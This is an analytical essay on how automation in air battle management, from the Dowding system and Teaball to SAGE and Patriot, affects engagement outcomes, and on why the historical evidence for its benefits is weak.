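# Automation and Human Command in Air Combat: How Electronic Battle Management Affects Engagement Outcomes

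## What air battle management does and how its effect can be measured

Air battle management means deciding which aircraft or missiles to send against which airborne targets, and directing them there. In the Second World War, officers did this with telephones and map tables. Today crews do it at computer consoles on the ground, aboard ships and in large radar aircraft. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), a manual shared by all the American armed services, describes the task as visualising where, when and with which forces to act against specific threats. Computers now do much of this work, but it is still unclear whether that changes who gets shot down, compared with people doing the same steps.

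Automation came to ground-based air defence with the guided missile. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes how gun batteries put up a "curtain of steel" and fired at whatever threatened them, with little coordination between units. Missiles cost too much for that. From the mid-1950s, commanders wanted to pick the most suitable unit and have it fire one missile, or at most two, at each incoming bomber, while their own fighters flew in the same airspace. They soon could not keep track of all this with voice radio and paper.

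### One aircraft, from detection to result

If a single aircraft flies towards an airfield at 250 metres a second and the defenders' radar first detects it 200 kilometres away, they have a little over thirteen minutes before it arrives. The steps they take in that time make up the engagement sequence, which many writers call the kill chain. The air defence manual of the U.S. Army (2020) divides the sequence into surveillance, detection, tracking and identification, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engagement, and assessment. It uses the term "kill chain" only for the line of commanders who may authorise a shot. The manual doesn't list approval as a separate step, although most of the argument about automation concerns it.

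A person can detect the aircraft by watching a radar screen for a new echo, or by searching the sky by eye and ear as gun crews once did. But Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. A computer can compare every radar return with a threshold all night, but it also flags some birds and rain.

A single radar echo gives little more than a position. A plotter with a grease pencil can join successive echoes into a path and read off course and speed, but only for a few aircraft at a time. A computer matches each new measurement to an object it already follows, then corrects its estimate of the object's position and speed. The result is called a track. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020), a survey of American warship defences, defines a track as the system's "sum total knowledge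 of an individual object". This includes the object's motion, its type and, where the system has one, a judgement of its allegiance.

Identification involves judging whether an object is real or a decoy, what kind of object it is, and whose side it is on. People can call the aircraft by radio, check the day's flight plans or send a fighter to look. A machine can send an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio signal that triggers an automatic reply from a friendly aircraft's transponder. It can also compare the aircraft's height, speed and route with stored rules. The US Navy calls such rules "doctrine". They also set how much evidence the system needs before it can identify a track.

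The defenders now have a hostile track and must choose what to send against it. They estimate where the aircraft is heading and when it will arrive, then look for a fighter or missile battery that can reach it before then. A controller can do this from a map and a list of which units have fuel and missiles left, but a computer can work out and rank every feasible pairing of unit and target almost at once. A controller facing one attacker hardly needs this help, but it may decide the outcome when there are forty.

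Next, someone with the authority to engage checks the choice against the rules of engagement and approves or rejects it. A machine can wait for approval before firing, fire unless someone objects, or apply the rules itself and fire without approval.

Bath explains that most weapons need a "fire-control-quality track", which is better than the track used in earlier steps. To produce it, the radar looks at the target more often or with a different waveform, or a second sensor contributes data. A computer then calculates when to launch a guided missile and where it will meet the target, whereas people did the aiming in the gun era.

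The last step is to check whether the target was destroyed. An operator can look for wreckage, or for a radar echo that slows and breaks up, and a computer can watch the track for the same signs. The defenders need the result immediately to decide whether to fire again. If each missile has a 70 per cent chance of a kill, the attacker has a 30 per cent chance of surviving one shot and a 9 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.3) of surviving two independent shots. That just meets the design goal the Army manual gives as an example, "less than 10-percent leakage". But the shots are not independent if both missiles are fired at the same bad track, in which case the second does not improve the chance of a kill.

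### Where battle management stops and fire control begins

Battle management includes choosing the target, choosing the shooter and giving the order to engage, while fire control includes aiming, launching and guiding the weapon. Both rely on detection, tracking and identification, often through the same radar. The American term "fire control order" can be confusing because it means the command that tells a unit to engage. U.S. Air Force doctrine lists such orders among the tools of battle management, along with warning conditions and weapons control status (the standing rule on how freely units may shoot).

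Judging a command system requires separating its performance from that of the weapons it directs. A missile that misses because its fuze failed is no evidence against the system that chose the target. Improving a single step also has a limited effect when every step must succeed. If six steps from detection to firing each succeed 95 per cent of the time, the whole sequence succeeds about 74 per cent of the time. Making one step perfect raises that to about 77 per cent, a difference that could easily go undetected in a real war. Automation can do much more where one step is far weaker than the rest, for instance when controllers have more targets than they can assign in the time available.

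### What the machine contributes, and who can stop it

People call a defence "automated" when a machine does any of three things. It may give human commanders better information. For example, a data link puts other aircraft's tracks on a pilot's screen, but the pilot still decides what to do. It may calculate. Missile Minder, a US Army command system that followed the first electronic ones of the late 1950s and 1960s, recommended which units should engage which threats. Or it may make the decision itself. When its crew sets it to automatic, Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system from the early 1980s, can fire at a ballistic missile while the operator only watches.

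In practice these overlap. Missile Minder's operators could let it generate the orders for a whole air battle. An operator who approves every recommendation without enough checking (automation bias) in effect lets the system's calculation become the decision. An automatic decision usually applies a rule that people wrote before the battle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff endorse automated aids because they let operators "manage by exception", but warn that such systems are "not infallible" and that operators must still exercise judgement to prevent friendly fire. One person may not be able to manage by exception and exercise that judgement at speed.

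Systems also differ in how much control a person has over firing. With a human in the loop, the system cannot fire until someone approves. The Washington Times (2024) gives the example of Iron Dome, Israel's defence against rockets, which detects a rocket and predicts its path but leaves the launch to a person. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless someone stops it. The same newspaper cites US Navy ship defences that can engage anti-ship missiles this way. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. Air defence has few clear examples of this. The shoulder-fired Stinger missile fits only after launch, when it homes by itself on the target a soldier picked. An on-the-loop defence also comes close when the operator has less time to veto a shot than they need to understand the display.

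The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a finer scale of ten levels, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, so the human is in the loop. At level 6, the operator has a limited time to veto the action, so the human is on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in whether it reports afterwards. One weapon can operate at several levels, so calling it "automated" means little without specifying the mode and the target. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, Patriot crews are allowed to engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically use automatic mode against ballistic missiles.

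### Four ways to keep score

The interception rate is the share of fighter missions, or of raids, in which the defenders meet the enemy. Sources differ on which they count, and the two rates can be far apart. Suppose ten raids cross a coast and the defenders fly forty missions. Twelve of the missions find the enemy, meeting eight of the raids. The interception rate is 80 per cent by raid and 30 per cent by mission. Of the four measures, this is the closest to battle management, since the controllers' job is to bring fighters to the enemy and what happens afterwards depends heavily on pilots and weapons.

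The exchange ratio is the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each of one's own lost in air combat. It is a popular measure but an unstable one, since a single further loss cuts a ratio of eight victories to two losses from 4 to 1 to 2.7 to 1. It also doesn't measure whether the attackers achieved their objective, so a defence can have a ratio of 4 to 1 even if it loses the airfield.

Leakage is the share of attackers that get through. It depends strongly on the size of the raid, because a defence that stops nine out of ten attackers may stop a much smaller share of a hundred that arrive together.

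Another measure is the number of friendly-fire incidents per engagement, where an engagement is an occasion when the defence attacks a target. The rate depends heavily on the denominator. In the first thirty days of the 2003 Iraq war, Brookings reports, Patriot batteries faced nine ballistic missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, nearly all of them friendly. Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. That is one loss in about 20,000 sorties, which describes the danger to a pilot on a given flight. It is also two friendly aircraft destroyed for every nine enemy attacks, which is closer to a per-engagement rate and so better indicates how far the decision to fire should have been trusted.

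Reducing leakage tends to increase friendly fire, since a battery that shoots at everything lets few attackers past but also kills its own side's pilots. A claim that automation "improved" a defence is therefore weak unless it covers both.

### Why the comparison is hard

Real engagements are the most important evidence, but they are poor experiments. Nobody assigns command systems to battles at random, and the people who count kills have reasons to overcount. Honest mistakes also inflate the total, as when two pilots fire at the same aircraft and each claims it.

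In 1991, in Patriot's first war, its batteries engaged Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles in automatic mode. The record is too weak to support Hawley and colleagues' description of the outcome as a dramatic demonstration of what automating the engagement could do. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 per cent of engagements, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 per cent had weaker support, such as radar data showing that a Patriot had come close. The Army had not collected the performance data needed to settle the rest. Five months earlier, GAO had told Congress that the two main documents behind the project manager's figure of 70 per cent success did not support it.

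The sceptics' evidence was poor too. GAO (1992) also examined a professor's conclusion that Patriot destroyed no Scud warheads, which relied heavily on 140 videos by television crews. Experts from universities, industry and government told the auditors that such footage could not reliably show hits and misses. There was also no control group. Some Scuds that no Patriot had engaged also broke up and landed as duds, so a dud after an engagement proves little. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a study of the whole air campaign, judged many postwar claims about advanced weapons overstated, misleading, inconsistent with the data or impossible to verify.

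Even a perfect count of kills would not show what caused them, because new command systems tend to arrive together with new missiles, more training and different force sizes. AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, reports that British pilots had at best managed a draw in exercises against American F-15C fighters. After they received Link 16, a data link that passes tracks between aircraft, they beat F-15Cs that had only voice radio by about 4 to 1. But they were also flying new tactics. The effect of those tactics can be fully credited to the link if they were impossible without it, but not if they would have worked over voice radio. Separating the two effects would require a third group that flew the new tactics without the link.

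The closest thing to a proper trial also concerns Link 16. RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* analysed an exercise of more than 12,000 sorties that the US Air Force ran in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. F-15s, some with Link 16 and some with only voice radio, flew in fights ranging from two against two to eight against sixteen. Airborne radar aircraft directed the F-15s in every case, and the opponents' capability stayed the same throughout. With Link 16, the F-15s' exchange ratio was on average two and a half times as high, both by day and by night. RAND undertook its study because it was unclear what had caused the gain. The trial is strong evidence that better information helps human pilots, but it provides no evidence about automated decisions, because pilots chose targets and fired in both groups.

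A fair test of automated decision-making would give both sides of the comparison the same information, sensors, aircraft, missiles and raids, and crews equally practised on the system they were using. The only difference would be whether a person or a machine performed the step being tested. Friendly and civilian aircraft would have to be present for the test to reveal mistaken attacks on them, and the enemy would have to be free to jam, deceive and adapt. Evaluators would score the results from recorded positions rather than participants' claims.

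The trial would also have to be large. Testers would need nearly 700 attackers against each defence to distinguish one that lets 10 per cent through from one that lets 15 per cent through, assuming the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. They would need more if attackers in the same raid tended to succeed or fail together. Effects on friendly fire are even harder to measure. With a baseline of one loss in 20,000 sorties, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without an incident to be 95 per cent confident that a new system was safer, five times as many as the Link 16 trial flew. Most knowledge of friendly fire therefore comes from inquiries into single accidents and from simulations.

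## Combining sensor reports into one air picture

Controllers can only send fighters against aircraft they know about, so they rely on the air picture, the full set of tracks that commanders and weapon crews see. Several sensors usually contribute to it, and because they report at different times and with different errors, two of them may show the same aircraft in two places. Before anyone can assign a target, a person or a computer has to work out how many aircraft there are and where they are, a process engineers call track fusion.

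### From separate reports to one track

Suppose radar A reports an aircraft at noon and radar B reports one ten seconds later. At 250 metres a second, an aircraft covers 2.5 kilometres in that time. The system therefore first moves A's report forward along the estimated course, so that both reports refer to the same moment.

The next step is to decide whether the two reports describe the same aircraft. Suppose sensor A's typical error in a given direction (its standard deviation) is 1 kilometre and sensor B's is 2 kilometres. Two reports of one aircraft will then typically differ by √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 kilometres. A gap of 3 kilometres is not unusual, so the reports probably describe the same aircraft, but a gap of 10 kilometres suggests two. If an error makes one raid appear on the map as two, a squadron flies to empty sky, and if it makes two raids appear as one, the second may meet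 no fighters.

Once the system has matched the reports, averaging them reduces the error. The best average weights each report by the inverse of its squared error, so A counts four times as much as B. The combined error is about 0.9 kilometres, slightly better than A's alone. This works only if the two errors are independent. If one radar's report arrives by two routes and the system counts it twice, the track looks more accurate than it is.

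The system then smooths the track over time. It predicts where the aircraft should be, compares that with the next measurement, and moves the track part of the way towards the measurement. Moving it the whole way would make the track jump with every error, while moving it too little would make the track fall behind whenever the aircraft turns.

Combining reports takes time, and the aircraft keeps moving. If it is flying at 250 metres a second, a position that is two minutes old is off by 30 kilometres. Extrapolation can correct for this only if the pilot has held the same course. A more careful method can therefore produce a worse picture if it takes longer.

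### Britain's network of people

In 1940 the Royal Air Force (RAF) combined sensor reports almost entirely by hand. Its first idea had been a more mechanical system, in which telephone lines would carry radar positions to a device at Fighter Command that would show each aircraft as a bright spot on a map. A participant recalls in Radar Pages' *Radar Personalities* that reporting positions to Fighter Command was not a success in the first exercise, in 1936.

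The network that replaced it is known as the Dowding system, after Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command. It began with Chain Home, a line of coastal radar stations that faced out to sea. Their operators telephoned reports to a filter room at Dowding's headquarters, where plotters placed coloured counters on a large map. The plotters switched colours every five minutes to match a clock on the wall, so anyone could see how old a report was. Neighbouring stations often reported the same formation in different places, so filterers judged which counters belonged together and placed a block at the best position, marked with a track number, a height and an estimated number of aircraft.

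The filter room passed each track to the group headquarters responsible for that part of the country. A group controller chose which squadrons to send, and a sector controller at one of the airfields steered them to the enemy by radio. Chain Home could not track aircraft inland, so once a raid crossed the coast the Observer Corps followed it by eye and ear and reported through its own centres. Direction-finding stations located the British fighters from their radio signals. Each level passed down only what the next one needed, and a pilot heard about little except his own target.

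The Air Ministry's *The Battle of Britain* (1941), a pamphlet for the public, explains why the RAF went to this trouble. Keeping enough fighters in the air to guard the whole coast would have been beyond "the biggest Air Force imaginable", so squadrons waited on the ground until a raid was imminent. Radar was still secret, and the pamphlet says controllers learned of raids from the Observer Corps and unnamed "other sources of information". It admits that in clear weather the raiders flew so high that they were almost invisible even through binoculars, and that in cloud the observers had to rely on sound alone.

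Radar was of little use without a network like this. On 7 December 1941, an American radar station in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft about an hour before they reached the island, and its crew reported them by telephone. The officer who took the call was expecting a flight of American bombers but did not know where they were. He assumed the radar had detected those bombers and did not pass on the warning.

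### Where the 90 per cent figure comes from

Histories of the Battle of Britain often state that the interception rate rose from 30–50 per cent before the war to about 90 per cent in 1940. The source is a short passage in an Air Ministry pamphlet. According to the passage, 30 per cent "was thought satisfactory" and 50 per cent very good in pre-war exercises, but the figure rose to 75, 90 and sometimes 100 per cent in the battle. The passage gives no dates, totals or average for these percentages and does not define an interception. Popular retellings have added an average, and some also attribute the lower figures to the fighting over France in 1940 instead of the pre-war exercises.

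In the only worked example, one group ordered up 21 squadrons on 27 September, and all 21 reported "enemy sighted". This is a rate per squadron sent. The rate per raid may have been much lower, since all 21 could have met the same few large formations. The count also includes any sightings made after the bombs had fallen.

The pre-war baseline is just as uncertain. In trials in 1936, controllers achieved interception rates above 90 per cent against bombers at a known and steady height, and about 60 per cent when the bombers changed height. After exercises in August 1939, Dowding reported that his fighters normally intercepted daylight raids "with ease and regularity". The pamphlet's figure of 30 to 50 per cent must come from other or harder exercises. Many of the raids in the summer of 1940 were also easier to find because they were very large and flew in good weather.

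The Ministry of Information issued the pamphlet in wartime, partly as publicity, and according to The National Archives' *Publicising the Battle of Britain*, followed it with an illustrated edition designed to sell. This doesn't make the figures false. Squadrons probably did find the enemy most of the time, and few could have done so by patrolling at random. But the passage doesn't show that the system doubled or tripled the rate at which they did so, because nobody can tell whether the two sets of percentages measure the same thing.

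### The dispute over the filter room

The filter room had a worse reputation within the RAF than the pamphlet suggests. On 11 January 1940 E. C. Williams, a scientist who studied Fighter Command's operations, completed a report on it. The room was meant to correlate radar reports but had become much more complicated. Williams found that too much control took place there and that the work was of "appallingly low standards". The RAF's official history, *Operational Research in the Royal Air Force*, lists supervising the filter room first among the work such scientists did on the command's aircraft reporting system.

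A contributor to the online forum thread *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain* summarises an archive file with similar complaints. According to this summary, fighters had missed interceptions even in a quiet period, and filtering had become less efficient since it moved to Fighter Command's headquarters. Junior filterers and their officers did overlapping work. The file's unknown author blamed the rapid growth of the radar chain, which had brought in less able operators as the instruments improved. A forum summary is weak evidence on its own, but it fits the January report.

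Most critics wanted to move filtering out to the groups. Each room would then handle fewer reports, and one bomb or fault could not stop filtering for the whole country. Dowding defended the central room in a letter to the Air Ministry on 31 January. A central room does have an advantage when a raid crosses the boundary between two groups, because it can follow the raid throughout, while two rooms may count it twice or each leave it to the other.

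The critics were right about the volume of reports, which was sometimes so high that the filter room asked some radar stations to stop sending them. Later, stations combined several formations into a single plot before reporting, which eased the load but lost detail that a controller might have wanted. Dowding resisted filtering at the groups until 1 October 1940, when the Air Staff forced him to accept it, and even then he delayed the change until all his fighters had new identification transponders. The RAF therefore fought and won the decisive weeks with the central room, though nobody tested whether group filtering would have done better.

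### Teaball, an air picture from the enemy's own radar

In 1972 the US Air Force needed an air picture of the area north and west of Hanoi, where American radar covered little of the airspace at low and medium altitudes. The Air Force resumed large-scale bombing of North Vietnam in May and soon began losing F-4 Phantom fighters to North Vietnamese MiG-21s. Ground controllers steered the MiGs behind the American formations, where they made one fast pass, fired a missile and left.

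A civilian from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, found a substitute. *TEABALL*, the civilian's once-secret memoir, released by the agency without the author's name, explains that North Vietnamese radar operators reported the distance and bearing of their own MiGs by radio. Staff at a central post plotted the positions by hand, much as the British had. Anyone who intercepted these reports could draw the same map. The Americans could also hear the controllers talking to the MiG pilots, which revealed what the pilots were about to do.

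In mid-July the developer's team replayed tapes of the previous day's MiG attack and plotted the positions as if it were happening live. The fighter controllers who watched thought they could have used the display, and General John Vogt, who commanded the air force in the theatre, approved a permanent centre code-named Teaball. It started in a van on an army truck at Nakhon Phanom, an air base in Thailand. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft relayed the North Vietnamese transmissions to linguists next door, who passed them to the van over field telephones. Plotters marked the positions on a lit sheet of plexiglass, four feet by nine. A controller read the board and spoke to the American pilots through another relay aircraft. By the developer's account, the centre supported its first mission on 29 July.

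*Wizardry for Air Campaigns* (Van Nederveen, 2001), a study for the US Air Force's Air University, reports that Teaball also received radar data from Disco, the call sign of the Air Force's airborne radar aircraft, and from Red Crown. Red Crown was a US Navy ship in the Gulf of Tonkin whose controllers directed fighters of both services. The study says an NSA computer called Iron Horse assembled and displayed the intercepts, whereas the developer describes plotting by hand, so it is unclear how much of the fusion a machine performed. This limits what Teaball can show about automation.

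The plots usually ran about two minutes late. Van Nederveen attributes the delay to the time it took to relay information from the intelligence sources, while Hankins (2019), in *Making a MiG-Killer*, blames the computer's processing. Two aircraft closing at 1,000 knots cover about 62 kilometres in two minutes. Pilots found Teaball useful for early warning, but once the enemy was near, most relied on Red Crown or Disco.

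North Vietnam soon tried to deceive the centre by having ground controllers pose as pilots reacting to American aircraft, to lure fighters towards MiGs that did not exist. The developer reports that intercept operators recognised the trick within thirty seconds, because a transmitter on the ground sounds different from one in an aircraft. Similar tricks had worked in the Korean War. Van Nederveen describes an American F-86 pilot who repeatedly took off in response to intercepted Russian speech and found nothing, because Soviet operators had been making fake transmissions on days when bad weather grounded their own aircraft.

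The North Vietnamese then launched their MiGs in radio silence. But they still had to warn their own missile batteries not to fire, and those warnings gave the number of MiGs, the airfield and a point on their route. An American operator worked out what the messages meant, so controllers could send fighters to a place where they knew the MiGs would arrive and the batteries would hold their fire.

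### Whether Teaball changed the exchange ratio

The developer claims that Teaball raised the Air Force's exchange ratio against MiGs from 1.16 to 3.80, "accounting in part for the destruction of nineteen enemy aircraft". If those nineteen are the victories counted in the second ratio, the Air Force lost 19 ÷ 3.80 = 5 aircraft. Two more losses, which could have happened in a single afternoon, would have cut the ratio to 19 ÷ 7, or about 2.7.

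Other counts cover different aircraft and dates:

| Account | Aircraft and period | MiGs shot down | Losses to MiGs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nederveen | All US, 10 May to 31 July | 31 | 21 | 1.5 |
| Hankins | Air Force F-4s, June and July | 8 | 13 | 0.6 |
| *TEABALL* | Air Force, after Teaball began | 19 | 5 (implied) | 3.8 |
| Hankins | Air Force F-4s, August to October | 21 | 6 | 3.5 |
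| Van Nederveen | All US, 29 July to the end of the war | 30 | 10 | 3.0 |

The figures all show an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the baseline. If nothing had really changed, luck alone would produce a swing as large as the one in the all-US figures more than one time in ten, and one as large as the Air Force's, from 8–13 to 21–6, about one time in a hundred. But June and July were unusually bad months, and Vogt wanted Teaball because of the losses in them, so some recovery was likely whatever he did.

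The totals also include fights that Teaball did not direct. On 29 July, Teaball's first day by the developer's account, F-4s shot down two MiGs and lost one of their own. *The Shootdown of Trigger 4* (Harmer and Anderegg, 2001) reconstructs the battle from five synchronised cockpit recordings and interviews with the crews. Red Crown steered the flight that shot down one of the MiGs, and the pilot who shot down the other saw it fly out in front of him.

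Their inquiry also revealed a gap in the air picture drawn from intercepted radio traffic, which can miss aircraft whose pilots stay silent. NSA records suggested that only two MiGs had been airborne and that one had landed safely, so an earlier researcher suspected that friendly fire had brought down the lost F-4. Harmer and Anderegg concluded that a MiG had shot it down and that at least two groups of MiGs had been in the fight.

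Teaball's radio relay often failed without warning, and these failures offer a better test than the before-and-after ratios because the pilots, aircraft and enemy stayed much the same whether Teaball was on or off. Hankins reports that five of the six F-4s lost between August and October went down while Teaball was not working. Angevine (2020), in *Adapting to Disruption*, counts three, possibly four, of the six. Neither count accounts for how often the link was down. If it was down a tenth of the time, even three of six losses during outages would be unlikely by chance. If it was down half the time, chance alone would produce three on average, and five or more about one time in nine.

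Van Nederveen credits Teaball with critical help in 16 of 59 engagements, while Hankins credits its directions with 13 of the 21 Air Force victories. If both are roughly right, the centre contributed to a minority of the engagements but a majority of the victories. Its help may have been very effective, but crews may also have been more likely to remember it after a victory.

The effect of the North Vietnamese reaction is harder to measure. The developer writes that by the second mission the North Vietnamese had realised what was happening and grounded their fighters, which let American aircraft operate freely for a week. This explanation is an American inference. If it is correct, the stand-down was one of Teaball's largest effects, but the exchange ratio leaves it out because it involved no shootdowns. If the MiGs stayed on the ground for another reason, such as repairs or retraining, part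 of the later fall in American losses had nothing to do with Teaball.

Red Crown is a weaker rival explanation for the change in late July, because the Navy had already upgraded the ships' radar in 1967 and Red Crown was directing fighters before Teaball opened. It probably still contributed. Teaball could warn a pilot early that MiGs were coming, and Red Crown could then give him a more current position for them during the last part of the interception.

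A stronger objection is that the pilots had also changed. Vogt insisted that the aircraft, environment and tactics had stayed the same and that the difference was largely Teaball. Yet the Air & Space Forces Association's *The Teaball Tactic* (2008) quotes him as saying that his pilots had also tightened their discipline, cut their radio chatter, practised air combat among themselves and abandoned their old four-aircraft formation. Angevine, however, writes that the Air Force kept that formation until the end of the war. Better practice could still account for some of the improvement.

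The Navy's experience shows how much training might achieve. By Angevine's count, Navy F-4s shot down 24 MiGs for two losses from January 1972 to January 1973, a ratio of 12 to 1, while the Air Force shot down 48 for 24 losses, a ratio of 2 to 1. The Navy had opened its Top Gun school after disappointing results earlier in the war, and by mid-1972 more than 200 airmen had trained there against aircraft that resembled MiGs. Air Force F-4 crews interviewed after the war ranked the Navy's training first among the reasons it had done better.

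The Navy's ratio also rests on so few losses that two more would have halved it to 6 to 1. Hankins's figures for June to October alone include three lost Navy Phantoms, one more than Angevine counts for the whole thirteen months. Hankins also points out that the Navy fought fewer MiGs and seldom met the advanced MiG-21. In the months when Teaball was busiest, the Navy shot down two MiGs and lost two Phantoms. Hankins concludes that "Top Gun worked, but 'Teaball' worked better", but four aircraft are weak evidence for that conclusion.

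The two services also used different versions of the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile. The Navy's version scored 23 kills in 50 firings, while the Air Force's newest version, which arrived during the summer, scored four in 31 attempted launches. Some of the gap between the services therefore comes from their missiles rather than from training or controllers.

The Navy's success shows that a force could do very well without Teaball, but it does not explain why the Air Force improved in August. The Air Force's own programme of training against MiG-like aircraft came too late to affect the war. The Navy's ratio also does not isolate the effect of training pilots, because the Navy had trained its controllers as well. Angevine notes that the Red Crown controllers worked closely with Top Gun graduates and knew how and when to give them information.

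## Computing intercepts and steering fighters from the ground

Once controllers have a track and have picked a fighter, they must give its pilot a heading that brings the fighter and the target to the same place at the same time. Pointing the fighter straight at the target wastes time, because the target keeps moving.

### The intercept calculation

Suppose a bomber is 200 kilometres due east of a fighter and flying north at 15 kilometres a minute (250 metres a second). The fighter can fly 25 kilometres a minute. If they meet after t minutes, the bomber will have flown 15t kilometres north and the fighter 25t kilometres in a straight line. The two paths and the original 200 kilometres form a right-angled triangle:

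(25t)² = 200² + (15t)²

This gives 400t² = 40,000, so t is 10 minutes. The bomber will be 150 kilometres further north by then, so the fighter must fly about 37 degrees north of due east, a compass heading of 053.

For other starting positions, call the distance to the target D, its speed v and the fighter's speed s. Let θ be the angle between the target's course and the line from the fighter to the target, so that θ is zero when the target flies directly away. The equation becomes:

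(st)² = D² + (vt)² + 2Dvt cos θ

The earliest positive solution for t is the time when the fighter meets the bomber. Sometimes there is no positive solution. In the example, a fighter slower than the bomber could never catch it, because the fighter could not keep level with the bomber on the way north. The same fighter could still meet a bomber flying towards it.

After five minutes on heading 053, the fighter is 100 kilometres east and 75 kilometres north of its starting point, and the bomber is still due east of it. A pilot who sees the target stay on one bearing while the distance shrinks is on course to meet it. If the pilot had kept the fighter's nose on the bomber, the fighter would have curved in behind it and taken 12.5 minutes to reach it, and the bomber would have flown 37.5 kilometres farther than it would have before an intercept on heading 053.

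This calculation assumes that the bomber flies straight and that the track is right. If the bomber turns east at the five-minute mark, the fighter is 100 kilometres behind and gains only 10 kilometres a minute, so it needs ten more minutes instead of five. A 5-degree error in the bomber's estimated course puts the meeting point about 13 kilometres off. Controllers therefore have to keep recalculating the intercept.

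Ground controllers can work out an intercept without a computer. During the RAF's trials in 1936, the scientist Henry Tizard proposed a shortcut for aircraft of similar speed. The controller imagined a line between the two aircraft and had the fighter fly at the same angle to it as the bomber, so that their paths formed two equal sides of a triangle. A practised controller could judge this by eye. Controlling intercepts becomes difficult when dozens of bombers and fighters are all turning at jet speeds. American controllers in the early 1950s still worked with slide rules, paper charts and grease pencils, according to Smithsonian magazine's *This Is Only a Test*.

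### What SAGE did

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, was the American and Canadian attempt to give this work to computers. The case for it rested on low estimates of how well existing defences would perform. *The Birth of SAGE, 1951-1958*, an official history by McMullen, reports claims that the radar network under construction in 1950 would stop only 5 to 30 per cent of attacking bombers. In 1952 about thirty scientists estimated that existing and planned defences had a kill probability of at most 20 per cent, and thought 60 to 70 per cent was achievable. But they also wanted a radar line across Canada, better fighters and new missiles, so the higher figure was not a forecast of what the computer would achieve alone.

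General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, thought the money would be better spent elsewhere. He told Congress in 1953 that any defence able to stop 25 per cent of attackers was highly capable, and that the Germans had lost only 6 to 8 per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. That comparison applies poorly to nuclear war, in which a single bomber could destroy a city.

For the near term, the head of Air Defense Command preferred a less automatic alternative to SAGE, a University of Michigan plan to improve human controllers' electronic displays and pass their data between stations. The Air Force chose SAGE without testing the two designs against the same raids. Such a trial would have come close to the fair test of automation that air defence still lacks.

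The first SAGE centre opened in 1958. *Sage*, a paper by Everett, Zraket and Bennington, engineers who worked on the system, describes how the centres operated. Each direction centre defended one sector of the continent. Radar stations sent it their reports as digital pulses over telephone lines. The computer, which had nearly 60,000 vacuum tubes and an identical backup, converted the reports to a single map grid and kept a track on each aircraft. It redrew the operators' screens every two and a half seconds. When an aircraft left the sector, the computer passed the track to the next centre.

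Over a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre. An operator could select a blip by pointing a light gun at the screen and squeezing the trigger. Once an operator had committed a fighter, the computer calculated where it could meet the target, updated that point as new radar reports arrived, and sent steering commands to the aircraft by data link.

In some fighters these commands went straight to the autopilot. An article republished by Pocket describes an interception in which the pilot operated only the throttle until the target came within range of the fighter's own radar. The pilot then took control, chose a weapon and fired, after which the autopilot flew the aircraft home. *Flight Controls, MA-1, SAGE*, a page on the enthusiasts' site F-106 Delta Dart, goes further, stating that the F-106 needed its pilot only for take-off, landing and malfunctions. Both accounts describe what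 the equipment could do, but neither indicates how often pilots used it this way.

SAGE also steered the Bomarc, a long-range surface-to-air missile, until the missile's own radar could find the target. Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Missiles in Air Defense, 1944-1964* records that Bomarc did not replace crewed fighters, although some planners had expected it to. It would have been hard to show that the missile could replace them. A U.S. Air Force evaluation found that the service had no target drones able to test either version of Bomarc at its design altitudes and speeds, or against realistic jamming.

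### The decisions that stayed with people

The system was semi-automatic in that Everett and colleagues left operators to decide what an aircraft was and which weapons to commit against it. The computer did the preparatory work for both decisions. It compared each track with the flight plans that airlines and military units had filed, and an aircraft counted as friendly if it kept to its plan, within a tolerance for weather and pilot error. If it strayed, the staff tried to contact it by radio and then sent a fighter to inspect it.

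The computer displayed which weapons were ready and where each interception would take place, and an officer chose which to use. Another officer, the intercept director, supervised the computer while it steered the fighter, according to an Air Force film transcribed in *SAGE Talk Transcript*. Operators also intervened where they were better than the computer, such as in recognising patterns on the radar screen.

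The fighter pilot remained the last check, and could see that a supposed bomber was an airliner or decide not to shoot. With the Bomarc missile, the last human decision came at launch, perhaps hundreds of kilometres from the target, and relied entirely on the identification shown on the screen.

### Jamming tests and the Sky Shield exercises

SAGE was never used in combat, because Soviet bombers never attacked North America. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* points out that by the time the whole network was working, in 1963, the main threat had shifted to ballistic missiles. SAGE crews came no closer to combat than the war games that Wright (2015) recalls playing "day after day". Everything known about the system's performance comes from exercises in which American and British bombers played the enemy.

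Deep River, the most informative of these tests, gets much less attention than the large exercises. In 1961 and 1962, American bombers flew twelve missions against one region, 30 to 40 at a time, while the testers varied the jamming. A once-secret paper by NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, gives the results for bombers at high altitude. Without jamming, SAGE's surveillance was "practically 100 percent effective". Moderate jamming, together with chaff (clouds of metal-coated strips that reflect radar), impaired it slightly. Powerful jammers that covered a whole band of frequencies impaired it seriously, and surveillance got worse still when the bombers also manoeuvred. The same computers and crews presumably faced every version of the raid, so the jamming is the most likely cause of the decline. The results cover only whether the defenders could see and follow the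 bombers, not whether they would have shot them down.

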